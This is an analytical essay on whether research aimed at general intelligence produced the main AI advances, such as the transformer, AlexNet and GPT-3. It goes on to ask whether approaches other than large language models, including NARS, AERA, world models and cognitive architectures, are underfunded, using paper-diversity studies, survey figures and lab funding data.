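The transformer came from Google, mostly from Google Brain, which the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute didn't consider focused enough on AGI to count. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, who introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), designed it mainly for translation. To translate "the bank of the river" into German, a program has to take "river" into account, or it may use the word for a financial bank. A transformer gives each word a set of weights that determine how much to draw on every other word. For "bank", "river" might get a weight of 0.7, and the other words would share the remaining 0.3.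 The network uses this weighted mixture to form a new representation of "bank". It repeats the process through several layers, and learns from examples how to assign the weights.

At the time, most translation programs used recurrent networks, which read words one at a time, in order. In a 50-word sentence, information from the first word had to pass through 49 steps to reach the last. A transformer connects any two words directly and, during training, processes all the words at once. It set a new record for English-to-German translation with less than a third of the computing the previous best system had needed.

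Both features mattered far beyond translation. Parallel processing made it practical to train much larger models on much more text. Developers can also use the design for anything they can cut into a sequence of pieces, such as an image, a recording or a computer program, because the pieces don't have to be words. OpenAI built all its GPT models on the transformer.

Vaswani and colleagues also tried the transformer on grammatical analysis, where it did well with little adjustment, and they planned to extend it to images, audio and video. They wanted a method that would be widely useful beyond translation, but that is a much more modest goal than AGI.

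### What the eight cases can show

The table sorts the cases by aim and effect. Chinook, the draughts program, is there only as an example of what belongs in the last cell.

| | Large effect on generality | Small effect on generality |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated a general aim** | DeepMind's Atari program; OpenAI's GPT series | Cyc; OpenCog; Soar; the Human Brain Project |
| **Did not state a general aim** | AlexNet; the transformer | Chinook and most other AI research |

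Aiming at general intelligence was clearly not enough to produce a large effect. Some large advances didn't need that aim, so the strongest version of the premise, that only teams aiming at general intelligence make AI more general, is false. Santilli could accept this and still think that AI won't reach AGI unless somebody aims at it. The cases don't rule this out, because AI's later progress has come largely from companies that aim at AGI.

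The table doesn't show how often either kind of project succeeds. It includes AlexNet and the transformer because they became famous, and it omits thousands of narrow projects that changed nothing. Failed general projects are easier to find because people remember a promise to build a mind. Without Chinook, the table would imply a success rate of two in six for general projects and 100% for narrow ones.

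An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose that 100 projects aim at general intelligence and five of them make AI much more general, while 50,000 projects have narrower aims and ten of them do. One side could correctly say that two-thirds of the advances came from narrow work, and the other that a project with a general aim was 250 times as likely to produce one.

Sorting people is even harder. Sutskever co-invented AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, where he led research and helped design the GPT models, as Clearer Thinking notes. We count AlexNet as work without a general aim because of what its creators said about it in 2012, but we don't know what they privately hoped for.

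The projects' methods fit these results better than their aims do. All four successes used deep neural networks whose abilities came mostly from training on large amounts of data. Cyc, OpenCog and Soar depended much more on knowledge or structure that people had designed, and the Human Brain Project tried to copy the structure of the brain. This pattern, too, comes from cases chosen with hindsight, but it suggests that a laboratory's method mattered more than its ambition, and that more people aiming at AGI in 1995 might mostly have produced more systems like Cyc.

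### Narrow parts or committed believers

One reading of this history is that specialised research supplies the parts and more general systems follow. DeepMind's Atari program combined AlexNet's code with a learning rule from 1989 and a method, taken from a 1993 thesis on robots, for replaying experience. GPT-1 combined the transformer with a training method that other researchers had used to classify documents. *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, a profile in MIT Technology Review, judged that most of OpenAI's breakthroughs came from applying far more computing power to other laboratories' inventions. A 2019 commentary on Zeus News called GPT-2 a step along a path that "the entire community is already on".

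Companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to want a general language model. Brown and colleagues begin with the point that a company will find most tasks too expensive if each new one requires thousands of labelled examples. Before GPT-3, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had trained models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters respectively. Nvidia and Google were not then known for pursuing AGI. Microsoft is a less clear case because its research division was on the 2020 list of AGI projects.

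The other reading is that the parts would have stayed small without people who believed in AGI. Google invented the transformer and could easily have afforded to train GPT-3. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a 2020 essay, put the cost at about $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for labour, together less than 0.1% of the roughly $20 billion that Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent per year on research and development. But OpenAI was the first to train a model that large, ten times the size of any comparable one.

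This may be because few people expected scale to be enough. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen says that many people had expected diminishing returns from larger models, and that most, Branwen included, were surprised when the returns didn't diminish. A comment on *Are we in an AI overhang?* says that the belief in scale was an extreme fringe theory held by Sutskever and a few others, and that it turned out to be right.

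OpenAI's choice of tests is better evidence for this reading than its willingness to spend. GPT-2 answered only 4% of questions correctly on a test based on real searches. Anyone who wanted a good question-answering product in 2019 would have trained a specialised model on questions and answers, which worked much better. Brown and colleagues knew this but still left out such training because they were interested in a model that could do any task.

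But what mattered was believing in scale, which isn't the same as believing in AGI. DeepMind had the same ultimate goal as OpenAI and a richer parent company, yet it didn't publish a comparable language model until December 2021. Someone who only wanted a better search engine could also have believed in scale.

The believers' main contribution may also have been to make GPT-3 happen sooner. Between February 2019 and February 2020, the largest ordinary language model grew about elevenfold, from 1.5 billion parameters to 17 billion, and OpenAI didn't build the larger one. Another year at that rate would have produced a model of GPT-3's size by about February 2021, nine months after OpenAI announced it. The delay would probably have been longer, because GPT-2 had itself encouraged others to build larger models, and a team that built one for specific products might not have noticed that it could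 learn from examples in the prompt. Still, about two years after GPT-3, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reported that several organisations had built their own versions and that people now found the result boringly obvious. Without the believers, GPT-3 seems much more likely to have come a few years later than not at all.

### A comparison that could decide

One could separate the two readings by comparing laboratories that, before GPT-3's results were public, had the same methods and enough money but different aims. Google Brain and OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 are the obvious pair. Google's internal records could show whether anyone proposed a much larger general model, what it would have cost, and why managers refused. If nobody proposed one, or managers refused because they saw no product in it, that would support the view that the advance required people who believed in general intelligence.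 If Google Brain was already preparing such a model for translation or search, OpenAI's aim mattered much less. But one pair of laboratories can't settle the general question, because they also differed in size, management and luck.

A larger study could avoid hindsight by choosing its projects from old records. A researcher could take random samples of papers from a large machine-learning conference and the AGI conference in 2010, then trace which later systems used their methods. The people judging each paper's influence shouldn't know which conference it came from. Because the two fields differed so much in size, the study would have to compare influence per researcher or per dollar. Large advances are so rare that a sample of a few hundred papers might contain none, so the study would need thousands of papers or a measure that also credits small contributions.

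## Whether approaches other than large language models are neglected

By 2025, companies were spending roughly $50 billion a year on research that could lead to AGI, most of it on large language models. The history of the main advances suggests that a laboratory's method matters more than its ambition. If so, this concentration could be a bigger problem than any shortage of people who want AGI. Supporters of other designs can easily show that their work gets little money, but it is harder to show that the work deserves more, since an approach may have few backers simply because it works badly.

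### What critics of language models want instead

Voss and Jovanović's main technical objection to language models is that they don't keep learning after release. They argue that general intelligence requires continual learning from a few examples with modest computing power, and they think purely statistical methods are unlikely to provide it. Developers train a language model on an enormous collection of text and then fix its parameters before releasing it. A new clerk who is told once that invoices now go to the Leeds office remembers it for years. A language model can follow the same instruction while it is in the prompt, but its parameters don't change, and retraining the model on new material can damage what it learned before.

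Some researchers favour cognitive architectures, whose designers decide in advance which abilities a mind needs and how these abilities share a memory. A new fact goes into the memory at once, and the parts that reason, plan and converse can all use it. The design works only if the designers have chosen the right parts, and the record of Soar and Cyc is not encouraging.

Pei Wang objects more to treating language models as the whole of AGI research than to the models themselves. Wang sorts projects by what they try to reproduce: the structure of the brain, human behaviour, the ability to solve practical problems, a set of mental functions, or the principles of rational thought. ChatGPT is an attempt to reproduce behaviour, Soar to reproduce mental functions, and Wang's own system, NARS, to follow rational principles. Wang thinks the best way to achieve one of these aims is usually a poor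 way to achieve the others. If so, spending another billion dollars on language models would do very little to help build a machine that reasons on sound principles.

NARS is designed on the assumption that it will never have enough knowledge or time. It gives each belief a frequency, which is the share of the evidence that supports the belief, and a confidence, which is usually w/(w + 1), where w is the amount of evidence. If the evidence is four swans, three of them white, NARS gives "swans are white" a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 4/5, or 0.8. After 40 swans, 30 of them white, the frequency is still 0.75 but the confidence is about 0.98. Each observation changes the belief immediately, with no separate training stage, much as Voss and Jovanović would want.

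AERA, another design on Wang's list, starts from a small amount of code called a seed. It builds many small models of cause and effect from its experience and uses them to predict what will happen and work out how to reach its goals.

The critics also disagree with one another, so a funder who wanted to support an alternative to language models would have to choose among many. Wang tries to build everything from a single technique, while other researchers design an architecture first and fill in the modules, or develop separate abilities and connect them afterwards. Florka argues in *Competing Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* that systems combining several techniques are more promising, noting that Soar began with one principle and added others because of practical limits.

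### How varied AI research is

Companies don't publish accounts that divide their spending by method, so most studies of the variety of AI research use papers. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, downloaded 1.84 million articles from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journal review. They took the papers in four AI categories and used their vocabulary to find AI research in other fields. An algorithm then grouped words that tend to appear together in abstracts, which produced more than 550 usable topics, including one that contained "patients", "clinical" and "healthcare".

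Klinger and colleagues measured diversity in three ways:

- Balance is how evenly the papers are spread over the topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares, so a high total means that a few topics dominate.
- The Weitzman measure adds up distances between topics, however many papers each topic has. Two topics are close if they often appear in the same papers.
- The Rao–Stirling measure combines shares and distances. For each pair of topics, it multiplies the two shares by the distance between the topics, and then adds up the results.

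To illustrate the difference, suppose a field has three topics. Image recognition and video recognition are a distance of 0.2 apart, and each is 0.9 from automated proofs.

| Images / video / proofs | Sum of squares | Weitzman | Rao–Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% / 45% / 10% | 0.42 | 1.1 | 0.12 |
| 45% / 10% / 45% | 0.42 | 1.1 | 0.23 |
| 90% / 5% / 5% | 0.82 | 1.1 | 0.05 |

Swapping the shares of papers about video and papers about proofs doesn't change the balance, but it nearly doubles the Rao–Stirling score because images and proofs have little in common. The Weitzman score stays the same even when nine papers in ten are about images.

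Two measures of the diversity of AI research, balance and Rao–Stirling, rose greatly after 2012, as deep learning took off, and stopped rising in about 2017. A third, the Weitzman measure, levelled off earlier. When Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with other methods, diversity again stagnated and in some cases fell, so it is unclear whether the field has narrowed or only stopped diversifying.

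They also compared samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015. Papers with at least one author from a company were less diverse by every version of every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, advertising and recommendations, and did less work on health, ethics and techniques outside deep learning. The results for 188 individual organisations were weaker. Companies tended to have lower balance and Rao–Stirling scores, but most of these estimates were too uncertain to rule out no difference. The narrowest organisations included MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, as well as Google and Microsoft.

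Companies accounted for about a tenth of the participation in AI papers, but papers involving them received about twice as many citations as other papers. This was still roughly true after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for topic and year. Companies could therefore have influenced what universities worked on, though citations don't prove they did.

In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) sorted 494,311 papers published in AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. Inequality between the topics fell until about 2012 and then rose. This nearly contradicts Klinger and colleagues' finding that diversity increased between 2012 and 2017. The sources may explain the difference. Klinger and colleagues used arXiv, and 94% of the AI papers they collected appeared after 2012, so part of the increase may have come from new groups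 of researchers starting to post there. They repeated their analysis with 1,000 papers from each year, but equal samples don't correct for a change in who was posting.

More seriously, neither study measures approaches to AGI. A paper on finding tumours in scans and a paper on steering a car belong to different topics, even if both use the same kind of neural network. As deep learning spread to medicine and driving, AI research could therefore have covered more topics with fewer methods. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), which is more relevant, reports that deep learning grew at the expense of other approaches that researchers were exploring in the 2000s. It argues that the field's emphasis on formal benchmarks helped cause this, and compares the result to growing a single crop, which can be extremely productive for a time.

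### The position in 2025

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", but in 2025 there were 3,720. The table gives each keyword's share of the 19,800 papers in 2025. The categories can overlap, and the first three cover families of related terms.

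| Keyword | Papers in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 3,720 | 19% |
| Diffusion models (mostly for generating images) | 2,101 | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1,202 | 6% |
| State space models | 42 | 0.2% |
| World models | 40 | 0.2% |

On these figures, language models are the largest approach, but many conference papers are about other approaches. Reinforcement learning has about the same share as in 2017, but the conferences are now eight times as large, so the number of papers on it has grown almost ninefold. Some of that growth comes from language models, because developers use reinforcement learning to train them. State space models are similarly hard to classify, because they are an alternative to the transformer but developers can also build language models with them.

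The shares also depend heavily on how papers are counted. Khanbayov and Kurban took keywords mainly from titles and author-supplied keyword lists. Counting every keyword that contains "language model" gives the 3,720 papers in the table, but counting only the label "large language models" gives about 1,300, or 7%. Both counts can miss papers that use a language model in research mainly about something else. A supporter of other approaches would reasonably want to include those papers, because relying on one tool makes a field less diverse even when its research topics vary.

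Counting papers that mention AGI is even less helpful. Kumpulainen and Terziyan (2022), in *Artificial General Intelligence vs. Industry 4.0*, examined 92 articles from a five-year period, found by searching three journals and two conferences for "artificial general intelligence", "human-level AI", "superintelligence" and two abbreviations. That is about 18 articles a year, even though the AGI conference and its journal were among the five sources. The small number is not strong evidence of neglect, because the search would miss work that uses other terms. For example, when DeepMind's researchers described their Atari program in 2015, they wrote of "general artificial intelligence" rather than "artificial general intelligence".

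Searches for the term also find papers that have little to do with building AGI. Raman, Iyer and Nedungadi (2025), in *Forecasting Artificial General Intelligence for Sustainable Development Goals*, found that the literature on AGI had spread into health care, education, clean energy and public governance. A count of papers gives an article about AGI and the law the same weight as a report on a model that cost $100 million to train, and it leaves out research that companies keep secret. A rise in mentions since 2022 would therefore show that more people were writing about AGI, but it would be a poor measure of how much work went into building it or which methods were used.

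### What researchers think a general system needs

AAAI's panel gave the diversity of research approaches its own chapter, and the society's survey shows that many members want more than language models. In the survey, 61.8% said that at least half of a system would have to be symbolic, meaning that it uses explicit rules or logic, to reach human-level reasoning, and 76.9% rated the integration of learning and reasoning as very important.

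About 260 people chose to answer the questions on reasoning, and those who work on logic were probably more likely to do so. It is also unclear what "half" means. Suppose a language model writes a program, runs it and uses the output to solve a problem. The program is symbolic but the model is not, and there is no agreed way to divide the credit between them. Systems in 2026 do this all the time, so someone could conclude that the field already follows the respondents' advice.

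The respondents supported some alternatives more than others. Of the roughly 150 who answered questions about robots and other AI with a body, 75% agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research. Only 35% thought that artificial evolution, in which programs compete and the best ones produce altered copies, was a promising way to achieve it. These answers are more useful to a funder than a general wish for variety because they show which approaches have more support.

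### New money for other methods

Two laboratories founded in late 2025 have raised about a billion dollars each for approaches that don't centre on language models.

Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to FutureSearch. AMI Labs works on world models, which predict how an environment will change after a given action. A robot can use such a model to compare the likely results of several movements before making one. LeCun's designs predict an abstract summary of the outcome instead of every pixel, because details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind are unpredictable and rarely matter.

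David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe. It aims to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human writing, which Silver compares to a fossil fuel. At DeepMind, Silver led work on AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of chess and Go and learned them by playing against itself. Extending this method to ordinary life is difficult because most tasks have no clear score and mistakes can have serious consequences. For example, nobody would let a program learn surgery through repeated failure, as it can with chess.

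The other new laboratories are less clearly alternatives to large language models. Thinking Machines and Reflection AI have both released models that compete in the same rankings as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion but reveals little about its methods. AMI Labs and Ineffable have together raised about $2.1 billion, or 13% of the roughly $17 billion raised by all five companies. Their combined total is about 2% of the investment that OpenAI announced in February 2026 alone.

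Still, $2.1 billion is a lot of money compared with almost anything except the leading AI companies, and about three times what the US National Science Foundation spends on AI in a year. NARS and AERA, by contrast, are the work of small university research groups. Excluding the four largest, the projects on the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's 2020 list averaged about ten people each. If each person cost $200,000 a year, the money raised by AMI Labs would pay for one such project for more than 500 years.

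LeCun and Silver are also leading figures in deep learning, and both are building on neural networks. Investors have started to fund alternatives to language models, but mostly ones that still use deep learning. Voss and Wang's complaint is still accurate for cognitive architectures and logic-based systems.

### Whether the money follows results

One reply to Voss and Wang is that investors back language models because the models have worked so well, as their scores on software problems and doctoral-level science questions show. FutureSearch notes that every prediction so far that language models would stop improving has been badly wrong. FutureSearch publishes forecasts of rapid progress, so it has a stake in this judgement, but the test scores support its claim.

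GPT-6 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3 answer Voss and Jovanović's objection more directly, because a system that could only repeat its training should do badly in unfamiliar environments. The model evidently worked out new rules as it went along, without any change to its parameters. Voss and Jovanović could reply that this is short-term learning, and that the model keeps nothing afterwards unless some other program stores its notes. The clerk who remembers the Leeds office needs no such program, but that difference matters much less if the notes work well enough.

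No cognitive architecture has a comparable record, but nobody has ever given one as much computing power, so the comparison is not a fair test. Success attracts money, which pays for better hardware and more data, and these make the successful approach look better still. Klinger and colleagues describe how neural networks once had the same disadvantage. Researchers had worked out many of the key ideas by the 1980s, but the computers and data that made them practical came decades later. A funder who judged neural networks by their results in 1995 would have rejected what later became the most successful approach in AI.

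This argument can excuse any failure, since supporters of any unsuccessful method can say they needed more money. But deep learning showed promise while it was still cheap, with systems such as AlexNet and GPT-1. Cyc, by contrast, had corporate funding for about ten years but never began to learn mostly by reading, as Lenat had hoped it would. The best evidence for an underfunded approach would be a small system that, as its developers add computing power or experience, keeps improving on a range of tasks they did not prepare it for. A few million dollars should be enough to find out whether NARS or AERA does this. If neither improves with ten times the resources, the case for giving either a thousand times as much is weak.

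Wang could also answer that NARS was never meant to do well on the tests that language models pass, since he thinks AGI projects have different aims. But anyone who defends NARS this way can't also call it a neglected route to the machines that OpenAI is trying to build. They would need to explain why a machine that reasons on Wang's principles is worth funding even if a language model can do more.

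### The case for unlikely bets

An approach doesn't need to be the most promising one to deserve some money, but its chance of success still matters. As an invented example, suppose that language models have an 80% chance of leading to AGI, and that another $1 billion would raise this to 80.1%. Suppose the same money would instead give a different design a 2% chance of succeeding if language models fail. Spending it on the different design would raise the overall chance by 2% of the remaining 20%, or 0.4 percentage points, which is four times the benefit of spending it on language models. If the different design had only a 0.2% chance, the benefit would be 0.04 points, and language models would be the better choice.

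Klinger and colleagues give three reasons for keeping several approaches alive. The dominant approach may have a serious defect, it may suit some users badly, and new inventions often combine ideas from different traditions. AlphaGo, for example, combined deep learning with an older method of searching through possible moves. They add that a single company can't expect to capture most of these benefits, so companies will tend to spend too little on variety even when they understand its value. They recommend patient investment in "runner-up AI techniques". An essay in OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* also suggests ways for governments to promote technological diversity.

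Klinger and colleagues also acknowledge that some variety may only reflect academics who haven't learned the newer methods, that officials can't easily judge unusual research, and that the people who propose it have a strong incentive to exaggerate its promise. Public budgets are small next to those of technology companies, but governments can still take part in large bets, as the British government did by investing in Ineffable through its Sovereign AI fund.

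The value of these bets also depends on how soon language models might succeed. FutureSearch's median forecast for when each company will first have a leading model is October 2036 for Ineffable and June 2039 for AMI Labs, and it expects OpenAI or Anthropic to have built superintelligence long before then. If so, even a method that works will arrive too late to affect who builds AGI first. The forecasts have very wide ranges, and FutureSearch admits that rankings of text-based models could miss what AMI Labs is doing. LeCun thinks language models will never reach human-level AI, so he can regard a thirteen-year project as sensible.
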